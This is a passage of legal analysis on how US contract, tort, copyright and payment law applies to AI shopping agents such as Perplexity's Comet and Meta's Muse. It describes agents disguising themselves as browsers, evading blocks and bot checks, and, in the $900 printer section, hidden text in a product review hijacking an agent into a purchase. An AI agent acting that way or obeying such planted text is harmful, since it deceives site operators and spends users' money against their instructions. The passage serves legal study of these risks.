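Pattison and colleagues say that this decision affirmed a boundary between public and private data. But the boundary came from the wording of Meta's terms, so another site can draw it elsewhere. Amazon's conditions, for example, apply when people "visit or shop at Amazon.com", which covers visitors who never log in. Amazon would still have to meet the test for notice and agreement to bind them.

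In May 2024 Judge William Alsup, of the same court, dismissed a similar lawsuit that X, formerly Twitter, had brought against Bright Data, mainly on the ground that federal copyright law displaced X's state-law claims about copying, including its contract claim. X's users own what they post and give X only a license to it. If X could use its terms to decide who may copy those posts, and at what price, it would have much of the power of a copyright owner without owning the copyright. In November 2024 Alsup let X go ahead with a narrower complaint based largely on the alleged strain on its servers.

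Other judges have been more willing to enforce contracts that restrict copying, and Alsup's reasoning is weaker when a store wrote its own product pages. It also has little to do with most of what a shopping agent does. Placing an order isn't copying, so a rule that agents must identify themselves at checkout gives Amazon no power resembling copyright. Alsup's reasoning is stronger in a dispute over screenshots a provider keeps or prices it collects.

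### Inducing users to break their terms

A site can also sue a provider for leading users to break their agreements with the site. This is a tort claim, so the provider need not have accepted the site's terms. In California, the site has to prove that it had a valid contract with the user, that the provider knew of the contract and deliberately acted to bring about a breach, and that the breach happened and caused the site a loss.

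Amazon could prove Perplexity's knowledge by citing the warnings it gave the company. California courts find intent even where a defendant did not seek a breach but knew that one was substantially certain to follow. Perplexity therefore could not fully defend itself by saying that it wanted people to shop and did not care whether they broke any terms. Customers could hardly use Comet's agent on Amazon without breaking the identification rule, because Perplexity chose the user-agent string.

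The closest precedent is *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). MDY sold a program called Glider that ran on users' own computers and played the early levels of the video game *World of Warcraft* for them. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned such programs in its terms. The trial judge ruled for Blizzard on its claim that MDY had interfered with its contracts with players, but the Ninth Circuit sent the claim back for trial because the parties disputed facts relevant to whether MDY had acted improperly. It also held that copyright law did not displace the claim. The maker of an agent that runs on the user's computer can therefore face this kind of lawsuit even if the maker never visits the site.

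Amazon would have another difficulty in California. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court held that interfering with a contract that a party can end at will is a tort only if the defendant committed an independently wrongful act, such as fraud. Amazon reserves the right to close accounts "in its sole discretion", and customers can leave at any time. Amazon could answer that *Ixchel* was meant to protect competition for customers and should not excuse breaches of terms still in force. It could also argue that disguising Comet as Chrome was wrongful in itself. Washington, whose law governs Amazon's conditions, requires an improper purpose or improper means for every claim of this type, so the disguise might matter there too.

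### What a breach costs

Contract damages are supposed to put the site in the financial position it would have been in if the user had kept the agreement. If an agent buys a box of printer paper that the customer would have bought from the site anyway, the damages are close to nothing. Contract law does cover some losses that don't count under the CFAA. Amazon could claim foreseeable advertising revenue if it could show how much it had lost because of an agent, although it is difficult to prove what one shopper would have looked at.

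Some sites' terms set the damages for a breach in advance. Since November 2024, X's terms have specified $15,000 for every million posts viewed by automated means in a day, or 1.5 cents a post. An agent that checks a few posts for its user would fall far below that threshold. Courts enforce such clauses if the amount is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is a penalty.

An injunction would be more useful to a site than damages, but to get one, a site suing for breach of contract must still show harm that money cannot repair. In August, the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of such harm weak. Amazon would need better evidence to win a new preliminary injunction, even if its contract claim is stronger than its hacking claim was.

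In *Who's Really at the Keyboard*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) advise retailers to prohibit agents explicitly, present their terms conspicuously and obtain consent to them, and keep records of warnings and blocks. These steps would help a retailer show that a contract was formed and that the other party knew agents were prohibited. They would do less to prove loss, unless the records also show what the agents cost the retailer.

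A site can close a user's account without suing or proving a loss. eBay's *User Agreement* lets it suspend or close an account if it believes the user has broken the rules, and take away discounts or a seller's special status. According to Pattison and colleagues, X's head of product threatened in 2026 to ban users who experimented with automated access. For an ordinary customer, losing an account is a much more realistic danger than a claim for damages. The threat also lets sites put pressure on agent providers, because people will not use an agent that could get their account closed.

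### Amazon blocks Muse

Meta released a personal agent called Muse that could shop on other companies' websites. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta refused. On September 20, 2026, Amazon began blocking the agent and showing a pop-up message to customers who used it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse and accuses Perplexity of misleading a court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the message as saying "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". Amazon also told customers in the message that they had agreed to those conditions.

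Besides explaining the block, the pop-up can help Amazon show that a customer knew its rule. Under *Berman*, a site does not have to prove that its notice was conspicuous if the user actually knew the terms. A customer who reads the pop-up and then gets around the block to keep using Muse can hardly claim not to have known the rule. If the agent dismisses the pop-up before the customer sees it, Amazon must again argue that what the agent read counts as the customer's knowledge.

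*Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* (Fielding, 2026) reported that Amazon called Muse a safety risk. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. It also accused the agent of scraping account data and bypassing the personalized parts of its pages. Meta had said at the launch that it kept passwords and payment methods in secure storage, where Muse could use them but not see them. Meta's statement is compatible with Amazon's claim about login details, since a system can store a password without showing it to the AI model.

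An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison fits an app that lists restaurants and sells their meals under its own name, but it fits less well when a customer asks software to use an account they already have with the store.

Amazon blocked Muse even though, according to Amazon, the agent did not identify itself. So a site can sometimes recognize an agent that does not identify itself, at least until the provider changes how the agent behaves. Amazon said Perplexity made such a change to Comet in less than 24 hours.

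MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) also reports the denied requests before the block. Amazon does not appear to have sued Meta over Muse. The two companies are business partners, and any agreement between them could matter more than the Conditions of Use, because Meta would have signed it. Despite the block, Muse had become the most active agent on retail sites by the Thanksgiving shopping season, according to HUMAN.

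## Property claims and technical barriers: server burden, robots.txt and disguised identity

A website operator may have trouble proving that an agent provider agreed to its terms, but some claims don't depend on agreement. The tort of trespass to chattels lets the operator object that an agent interferes with its servers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 copyright law, lets it object that the agent got past a technical barrier.

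### Trespass to a server

A chattel is a piece of movable property, such as a horse, a car or a server. Someone who intentionally interferes with another person's chattel is liable if the interference causes harm. Landowners can sue over harmless intrusions, but owners of movable property generally can't, partly because the law lets them use reasonable force to protect it. A website operator can protect its servers by blocking unwanted visitors.

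In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), Judge Ronald Whyte of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied this tort to a company that copied eBay's listings. Bidder's Edge let shoppers search more than 100 auction sites at once. In 1999 eBay allowed it to crawl the site for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a license. They disagreed mainly about how Bidder's Edge should get the listings. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query the site only when one of its users searched for something, which would reduce the load, but Bidder's Edge wanted to keep its own copy of the listings. After the talks failed, eBay blocked 169 IP addresses, and Bidder's Edge got around the blocks with proxy servers, which pass on requests and hide where they came from.

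Bidder's Edge sent 80,000 to 100,000 requests a day, which eBay estimated made up 1.11% to 1.53% of the load on its listing servers. eBay had no evidence that this slowed the site or drove customers away. It claimed damages of $45,323 to $61,804, calculated as a share of its total running costs, but Whyte noted that eBay had not shown any extra spending.

Whyte granted a preliminary injunction anyway, because Bidder's Edge had deprived eBay of part of its servers' capacity, however small. He also thought that if he refused, other companies would crawl eBay too, until the site slowed or crashed. Bidder's Edge argued that nobody can trespass on a public website. Whyte answered that the servers were private property, which eBay opened to the public on conditions.

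Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court applied a stricter standard of harm. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticizing the company's employment practices, to as many as 35,000 addresses at a time. He continued after Intel told him in writing to stop, and he used different computers to get around its blocks. The court found no trespass, by four votes to three, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their functioning. Intel's staff had spent time trying to block the messages, but the court held that this lost time was not an injury to the computers.

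The trial judge in Amazon's case counted the hours employees had spent blocking Comet as a loss under the CFAA, but those hours would not establish trespass under *Hamidi*.

The court in *Hamidi* read *eBay* as relying partly on the harm many crawlers could do together. A threat of harm can still justify an injunction, but an operator needs evidence of that threat. Judge Whyte's other reason in *eBay*, that any use of capacity is an injury, no longer holds in California after *Hamidi*, because the state's supreme court has final authority over its tort law. Whyte also asked only whether irreparable harm was possible, but since the Supreme Court decided *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), federal judges have required proof that it is likely.

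### One agent, then a million

If an agent requests 20 pages to make a purchase, a million agents shopping in one day would add 20 million requests. For a store that normally receives 2 billion requests a day, that is an increase of 1%, slightly less than eBay's estimate for Bidder's Edge. For a small shop that normally receives 50,000 requests a day, a thousand agents would add 40%.

| Visits in one day | Added load | Under *eBay* | Under *Hamidi* |
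|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, large store | 0.000001% | Possibly trespass, if others would follow | No trespass |
| A million agents, large store | 1% | Probably trespass | No trespass without evidence of actual or threatened impairment |
| A thousand agents, small shop | 40% | Probably trespass | Probably trespass if pages slow down or the shop has to buy more capacity |

These figures probably overstate the burden, because many customers would have visited the store themselves. An agent that opens the same 20 pages its user would have opened adds no load, though one that checks a dozen stores before buying from one may add eleven visits. Even then, it fetches pages only when a user wants something, as eBay asked Bidder's Edge to do.

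To combine a million visits into one claim, the store must also show that the provider is responsible for them. If each customer is the visitor, as the Ninth Circuit held for Comet under the CFAA, no single visitor burdens the servers. But the Ninth Circuit said it was not deciding tort claims, and tort law can hold a company liable for interference it deliberately causes through other people.

Pattison and colleagues think reports of AI traffic overwhelming websites have made trespass claims more promising. Reddit included a trespass claim in its June 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic, as it mentions in its *Complaint* (2025) in a separate case against Perplexity.

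### Barriers that copyright law protects

Section 1201(a)(1) forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does this if, in its ordinary operation, it requires visitors to supply information or go through some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumventing it means avoiding, bypassing or disabling it without that authority. Section 1201(a)(2) forbids supplying tools designed mainly for circumvention.

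Anyone injured by a violation of the DMCA's anti-circumvention rules can sue, and a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of the amount lost. That makes the DMCA attractive to a website operator that would struggle to show $5,000 in losses under the CFAA.

A robots.txt file normally fails the definition because a visitor can reach the page without reading the file. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York dismissed a § 1201 claim against OpenAI for this reason. Ziff Davis, the publisher of PCMag and Mashable, had brought the claim. Stein compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. He let other claims continue, including one that ChatGPT's answers infringe copyright. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, describes the § 1201 ruling as the first of its kind in AI copyright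 litigation.

The legal status of robots.txt may differ if a server enforces it. In *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), a federal judge in Pennsylvania treated robots.txt as an access control because the Internet Archive's servers used it to determine which archived pages to show.

A CAPTCHA fits the definition much better, since a suspected bot must pass a test before it sees the page. A simple rate limit is harder to classify. If a site serves the first 100 requests from an address and refuses any more until the next day, the visitor has to wait but doesn't have to supply anything. Switching addresses to get around the limit looks like bypassing, but a court would first have to find that the limit controls access. The operator would have a stronger case if request 101 triggered a CAPTCHA.

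### Reddit and Google against SerpApi

SerpApi sends automated searches to Google and sells the results to companies including Nvidia, Uber and Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Google tries to stop such searches with SearchGuard, a system that tests visitors' browsers and uses CAPTCHAs. Reddit and Google have sued SerpApi for bypassing SearchGuard.

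Reddit, which licenses its content to Google, sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies in October 2025. It alleged that Perplexity used SerpApi to take Reddit posts from Google's search results. Perplexity replied that merely buying scraped data isn't illegal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026).

In July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer, also of the Southern District of New York, let Reddit's main § 1201 claims proceed against both companies. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the defendants had argued that SearchGuard could not control access to pages that any human can read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a front door with facial recognition that opens only for residents.

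The judge found it plausible that SerpApi circumvented SearchGuard with proxies and fake user-agent strings. Perplexity could also be liable, since Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries itself. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Reddit still has to prove them.

Google has had less success with its own system, SearchGuard. On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California permanently dismissed Google's claims over search results that contain no copyrighted content. She let Google try again over content it licenses from others, such as photographs, but required it to show that the copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard to protect their works.

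Google's amended complaint relied on agreements with Reddit and two unnamed companies, and on its own privacy policy. SerpApi (2026) objected that Google had not quoted the agreements. It also pointed out that one of Google's example images was a 1921 photograph of Babe Ruth, now in the public domain.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the amended complaint on November 9. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, stresses that she did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful. She gave Google until November 30 to file a third version, and it is not clear whether Google did.

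The two judges' rulings conflict less than the results suggest. Reddit described specific terms requiring Google to protect Reddit's content, while Google at first said little more than that it had licenses. A newspaper that owns its articles can easily meet the authorization requirement. An online marketplace may have to show that its sellers authorized its bot defenses to protect their photographs and product descriptions. A bare checkout form may contain nothing protected by copyright.

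Courts disagree about whether using a valid password without permission is circumvention, a question that arises when an agent logs in with its user's password. In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems* (2004), a New York federal court held that it is not, reasoning that the password worked as intended. A California federal court rejected that reasoning in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010).

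### The company that supplies the tool

Ticketmaster's lawsuit against RMG, which made ticket-buying software for brokers, shows how a toolmaker can be liable for what its customers do. In October 2007 Judge Audrey Collins of the Central District of California granted Ticketmaster a preliminary injunction. She found that Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA probably controlled access to copyrighted pages and that RMG probably supplied a tool to bypass it. She did not rely on the CFAA, because Ticketmaster had not shown a loss of $5,000.

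Collins also found that RMG was probably liable for copyright infringement. A browser copies each page it displays into the computer's memory, and Ticketmaster's terms permitted those copies only if visitors followed its rules, including a ban on automated programs. The brokers therefore made unlicensed copies, and RMG helped them.

In comments on McCarthy's account of the Amazon ruling, Eric Goldman asks whether the RMG case means Amazon should beat Perplexity under some other legal theory. The copyright infringement theory probably wouldn't work now, because in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), which concerned a program that played *World of Warcraft* for its users, the Ninth Circuit held that players who broke the ban on bots had breached a contract but had not infringed copyright.

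The theory about tools is more promising for Amazon. In the same decision, the Ninth Circuit held that MDY had violated § 1201(a)(2) by selling a program that evaded Warden, the game's bot detector. The program ran on players' own computers, so a company cannot defeat this claim merely by showing that its customers are the ones visiting the site.

The maker of a general shopping agent could argue that, unlike MDY, it did not design its product mainly to evade a detector. But § 1201(a)(2) also covers a "component, or part thereof", so a court could examine a CAPTCHA-solving feature separately from the rest of the agent. The website operator would still need to show that the barrier protects a copyrighted work and that the copyright owner authorized that protection.

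### Whether ignoring robots.txt is negligent

A robots.txt file can still serve as evidence in other claims. In *eBay*, Whyte relied partly on eBay's notice to automated visitors when he found that Bidder's Edge had no permission. Chang and He (2025) argue in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* that the file can also form a contract. On their account, the operator offers its pages on the conditions in the file, and a company accepts by sending its robot in. They rely heavily on English cases, including one about a parking garage's ticket machine. American courts that require clear notice and agreement would probably be harder to persuade.

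Chang and He accept that this argument fails if robots.txt excludes robots from the whole site, because the operator is offering them nothing. Trespass to chattels often fails against scrapers too, because the harm is intangible, so they propose using negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. They want courts to recognize that companies running robots owe websites a duty of care, which they think would deter harmful scraping and divide its costs more fairly.

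Robots.txt could support such a claim in two ways. Operators can use the file to tell a company which visits they consider harmful, and judges can treat a common industry practice, such as following robots.txt, as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Chang and He describe a Chinese case, *Baidu v. Qihoo 360*, in which the court held that Baidu's file was not a contract. But because Qihoo used a robots.txt file itself, the court found that it recognized the convention and had breached commercial ethics by ignoring Baidu's file.

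The proposal faces serious obstacles in the United States, where courts generally don't award negligence damages for financial losses that don't result from injury to a person or property. An operator's loss is usually of this kind when a robot leaves the server working normally, and the operator may already have a trespass claim if the robot impairs the server.

An operator's robots.txt file also seems a poor test of reasonable care, because an operator can exclude a robot for being dangerous or for belonging to a competitor, and fetching one page slowly is harmless in either case. The technical standard for robots.txt, published in 2022, says that its rules "are not a form of access authorization." The standard was written for crawlers, and people disagree about whether an agent that opens a page at its user's request counts as a crawler.

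A negligence claim seems most useful when the harm is accidental. If a faulty agent takes a small shop's site offline by reloading its pages thousands of times, the shop has suffered a real interruption. If the agent's provider ignored a robots.txt request to stay off those pages, it would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

### What a disguise proves

A false or generic user-agent string isn't illegal in itself, but it can help an operator prove part of a claim.

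| Claim | What a disguise can help prove | What the operator must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | The provider knew that the site objected | Access by the provider, lack of authorization, and loss |
| Trespass to chattels | The visit was outside the operator's consent | Actual or threatened harm to the servers |
| § 1201 | Circumvention, if the disguise got the agent past a bot check | An access control that protects a copyrighted work with its owner's authority |
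| Contract | Breach, if the terms require agents to identify themselves | Agreement to the terms, and loss |
| Interference with contract | The provider used improper means | A breach by the user, and loss |
| Negligence | The provider defeated a precaution | A duty of care and a kind of harm the law compensates |

The circumstances in which an agent uses a user-agent string matter more than the string itself. Comet's use of Chrome's string is weak evidence of intent to deceive, because some ordinary browsers use it too. The evidence is stronger if a provider changes the string after a site blocks its agent. An agent that answers "no" when a site asks whether it is automated makes a much clearer misrepresentation.

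An operator might also sue for fraud, but it would have to show that it reasonably relied on a false statement and lost something as a result. Reasonable reliance on a user-agent string is hard to show, since operators know that senders can write anything in it. A false answer to a direct question would be better evidence, but the operator would still have to show a loss. If the agent paid full price for a box of paper and the store delivered it, the store may have lost nothing.

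## Orders and agreements an agent makes for its user

When a user's agent orders a box of paper, it fills in the checkout form and the store's server accepts the order. No person may be watching on either side. American statutes have treated such exchanges as real contracts since about 2000, so the store can expect payment and the user the paper. The statutes are much less helpful when the agent buys something its user never wanted.

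### Contracts that nobody read

The state laws that recognize contracts made by automated programs follow the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)*, or UETA, a model statute by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. This definition fits a shopping agent well, although the drafters had simpler machines in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier.

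Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and an electronic agent can also form one with a person. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A user who sends an agent to buy paper therefore can't get out of the purchase just because they never saw the checkout page. Ordinary contract law determines the terms of the contract.

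Section 9 determines whose contract it is by attributing an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". The comments treat the actions of a person's electronic agent as that person's own and describe the agent as a tool, the word the Ninth Circuit used for Comet's agent 27 years later. The store can prove in any manner that an order was the customer's act, for example by showing that it came through the customer's login. The customer can respond with evidence of forgery or hacking.

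One comment attributes the act to the person "operating or programing the machine". In 1999 the operator and the programmer were usually the same company. With Comet, the user operates the agent and Perplexity programs it. A store will nearly always pursue the user, whose account, card and address are on the order, but the user can cite the comment if the provider's programming caused the mistake.

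The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also covers New York. Under 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h), a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that the statute doesn't define what makes an action attributable, which leaves that question to state law.

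### Undoing a mistaken order

Agents sometimes place mistaken orders. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* columnist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) protects people who make a mistake while dealing with a machine, but not people whose own machine makes the mistake. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a store's order form can cancel the order if the store's system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. To cancel, they must notify the store promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The store can't remove this right in its terms.

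A shopper can't use this rule when their agent makes the mistake, because the comments limit it to human errors and leave an electronic agent's errors mostly to the general law of mistake. Most stores also fall outside the rule because they show a confirmation page before taking an order. That is reasonable when a person reads the page, but when an agent places the order, the page may appear only to the software that made the mistake.

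The general law of mistake also makes it hard for buyers to get out of a contract. If only one side was mistaken, that side usually has to show that the other knew or should have known of the mistake, or caused it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Even then, a court can refuse to undo the contract if the mistaken side took the risk of being wrong. A store that sells a printer at its normal price to a logged-in customer has no reason to suspect a mistake.

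### Whether an AI agent is an agent in law

The Restatement, an influential summary of American agency law that Desai and Riedl quote, describes agency as a consensual relationship in which the agent acts for another person, the principal, under the principal's control.

A program cannot consent, owe the loyalty that a human agent owes, or pay damages. Its inability to pay damages matters to stores because a human who wrongly claims to have authority can be personally liable to the other side. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

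Lawyers are still tempted to borrow the rules, because agency law has long dealt with people who go out to buy one thing and come back with another. It uses these ideas:

- Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do, as a reasonable agent would understand the instructions.
- Apparent authority exists when the principal's own behavior leads an outsider reasonably to believe that the agent has permission.
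- Ratification happens when the principal learns what the agent did and accepts it anyway, for example by keeping the goods.

In an example from Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an agent books a connecting flight that meets every criterion its user gave but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. If the agent is only a tool, the booking is the user's and a court has little more to consider. Under the doctrine of actual authority, the court can ask whether a sensible assistant would have understood that the ticket had to be usable.

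Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents, because incentives and penalties meant for people are the wrong way to control software. They would use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. APIs, the channels through which programs send each other requests, can prevent some of these harms by limiting what an agent can do. Desai and Riedl also find that computer science has no equivalent of an agent's duty of loyalty, and they want developers to train models to be loyal.

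This is good advice for developers, but it doesn't help a judge decide who pays for a printer that has already arrived. Whether the software counts as a "tool" or an "agent" affects that decision less than one might expect. An order placed by a tool is the user's own, and if an agent went beyond its instructions, the store can usually still hold the user to the order under apparent authority, since it came from the user's account with the user's card.

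The two approaches agree when the store knew the agent's limit. Suppose the agent sends the store a signed record that the user approved up to $100, and the store accepts a $900 order. The store could hardly claim that the agent appeared to have authority. It also had reason to know of a mistake, so the user could probably cancel under ordinary contract law.

A court could instead treat the agent provider as the user's legal agent. The provider is a company, so it can consent to that role, owe duties and pay damages. Providers would answer that they sell software and don't agree to act as anyone's buyer. Being treated as a legal agent would hurt providers that take commissions from stores the most, because a legal agent generally can't profit secretly from the principal's business.

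### The $900 printer

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a printer for no more than $100. The agent buys one for $900 from a store where the user has an account and a saved card.

In the simplest version, the model treats the user's $100 limit as a preference and buys a $900 printer. The store displayed the correct price and shipped the printer the agent ordered. Sections 9 and 14 make this the user's contract, section 10 gives no right to cancel, and the store had no reason to know of the mistake. The user is probably bound unless the store accepts returns. Under agency law, the agent had no actual authority to spend $900, but the store has a good argument that it had apparent authority. If the user sets up and uses the printer knowing what it cost, the user has probably ratified the purchase.

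The user might then claim the difference from the provider. Goodwin says the payment statutes do not settle such disputes, so the result depends on the common law and on facts such as what the user said and what records exist. A $100 limit is unusually easy to prove. The provider's terms may restrict what the user can recover.

Now suppose the product page and checkout showed $90, but the store's system recorded the agent's order at $900. The UETA comments discuss a similar case, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and a computer changes the order to 1,000. Here the store's system made the change, so the user has a strong argument that they agreed to pay only $90, or at least that they can cancel. The argument is much weaker if the final checkout page showed $900 and the agent clicked anyway, since the store can say it disclosed the price.

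The case is harder when someone hijacks the agent, for example by hiding text in a product review that makes it order the $900 printer. If the seller planted the text, contract law lets the user cancel the purchase as a victim of fraud. If a stranger planted it and had the printer sent to another address, the user and the store are both innocent, but one of them must bear the loss.

If an attacker's instructions cause a user's agent to place an order, a court could reasonably side with either the user or the store. The user would say that the order was the attacker's act, like a forged signature. The store would reply that nobody forged anything, since the user's own software placed the order from the user's own account. UETA's drafters mention evidence that "a hacker intervened", but they were probably thinking of someone who impersonates the customer, not someone who gives the customer's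 software new instructions. Agency law doesn't clearly settle the question either, because the user left the agent logged in with a saved card but did nothing to suggest that a stranger was allowed to direct it.

### Who bears the payment loss

A user who loses a dispute with the store may still get the money back through a bank, because payment law has its own tests for authorization.

Regulation E is the federal rule for debit cards and most other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and that gives the consumer no benefit, as quoted in Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*. According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), the consumer's loss from such a transfer is limited to $50 if they report it within two business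 days, and to $500 after that. A consumer who doesn't report it within 60 days of the bank statement can lose everything taken later.

Under the official commentary, as Chargeflow describes it, these limits don't protect a consumer who gives a card or code to a relative or co-worker who then overspends. The consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop honoring that person's payments.

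Lawyers disagree about whether AI agents fit this rule. Goodwin considers it largely settled that users who hand over their credentials bear the loss. Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no guidance on the question from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator.

Goodwin's view seems right for an agent that misreads its instructions. The $900 transfer is not unauthorized whether the agent counts as a person, to whom the user has in effect lent the card, or only as a tool the user paid with. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* calls this a gap in consumer protection, because Regulation E's test is whether the consumer authorized the payment, and it has no category for a payment that the consumer did authorize but software carried out badly. In March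 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the CFPB to let consumers who use approved agents keep their right to have errors fixed.

The user has a better case if the agent was hijacked. In its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, the CFPB treats person-to-person transfers as unauthorized if a thief made them with login details taken in a data breach or obtained by deception. A hijacker directs software that can use the login details but never sees them. It would be odd to protect consumers less for that reason, but a bank could argue that the consumer had given the agent access.

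Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. A payment counts as authorized if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This test is broader than Regulation E's, so it is harder for the user to show that an agent's purchase was unauthorized. But credit-card users can dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the store did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some people to file such disputes when they simply dislike what their agent chose. If the card issuer agrees, it credits the account, and in practice the merchant bears the loss.

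The bank usually recovers the money through a chargeback, which takes the payment back from the store's bank under the card network's rules. The store can contest it with evidence, such as proof of delivery. But TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* notes that the networks' dispute files have no place for what the user asked the agent to do or how the agent interpreted it. Those facts matter most in the printer case.

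| Cause of the $900 order | Contract with the store | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads the limit | Probably binds the user | User probably bears the loss | User probably bears the loss, unless a dispute over the goods succeeds |
| Store shows $90 and charges $900 | Probably not binding at $900 | User can dispute the wrong amount | User can dispute the wrong amount |
| Seller hijacks the agent | User can cancel | User has a good claim if they return the printer | User has a good claim, and the seller should bear the loss |
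| Stranger hijacks the agent and takes the printer | Unsettled | Unsettled, but the user has a good argument | Unsettled; the store often bears the loss if the user wins |

Businesses have less protection when they pay by wire. Goodwin explains that under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to cover even an unauthorized payment. A company whose hijacked agent passes the security procedure may therefore have no claim against the bank.

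### The card networks' own rules

In 2025, Visa and Mastercard began building systems that identify agents when they pay. These systems replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that only a particular agent can use. The bank can then tell that an agent is paying, and the network can compare the payment with what the user approved. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's system rejects payments that exceed the user's limits. A working $100 limit would block the purchase of a $900 printer, so there would be no order to dispute.

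Visa also wrote rules for agent payments, which *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates to April 18, 2026. Chargeflow reports that the October edition requires a company that offers payments by agent to verify the cardholder's identity, obtain consent, use only the criteria the cardholder set, and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. The cardholder is responsible for whatever that company does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", in the wording TinyFish quotes.

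If a provider ignores a $100 limit, it breaks Visa's rules and can lose its place in the program, but the cardholder is still responsible for the purchase. Visa added no dispute procedure for agents, so the ordinary ones apply. Goodwin notes that a provider that follows the network's rules can still face a claim from its customer.

In April, Mastercard's public rules did not address agents, according to FBT Gibbons, and the guidance Mastercard has published since does not allocate losses. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of losses among the merchant, the card issuer and the agent's provider as largely unresolved, except in straightforward fraud.

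Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that American Express had promised to absorb some of these losses by protecting cardholders from mistaken purchases by registered agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* requires that the agent has sent the company the purchase instructions the cardholder approved, and that the cardholder first tries to return the goods. The $900 printer would probably qualify, because anyone can check a purchase against a $100 limit. A claim over a request for the "best" printer might not, since American Express may reject claims that depend on taste. The company described the protection as a future offer and had not yet published the full terms.

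All of these programs depend on the agent identifying itself to the network. An agent that types a saved card number into an ordinary checkout form looks like any other customer, and Forter's figures suggest that most agent orders still bypass commerce protocols. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, users approve every payment with a check such as Face ID. That should prevent many mistakes, but a user who approves a $900 charge without reading it will have trouble disputing it later.

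Some agents pay without cards. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website instantly in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar. x402 has no chargebacks, so a user whose agent spends $900 through it has to ask the seller for a refund.

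## Who pays when a hijacked agent harms a site

A hijacked agent can also harm the website it is using. Instructions that a stranger planted in something it read may lead it to post advertisements from its user's account, leave fake reviews or delete records. The site operator could try to recover its losses from the attacker, the user, the agent provider or the model developer. In the August ruling on Comet, Smith wrote that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for AI agents, and probably no court has yet decided who pays when someone hijacks one. Lawyers have to argue from older cases about hackers, careless owners and defective products.

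### How often hijacking works

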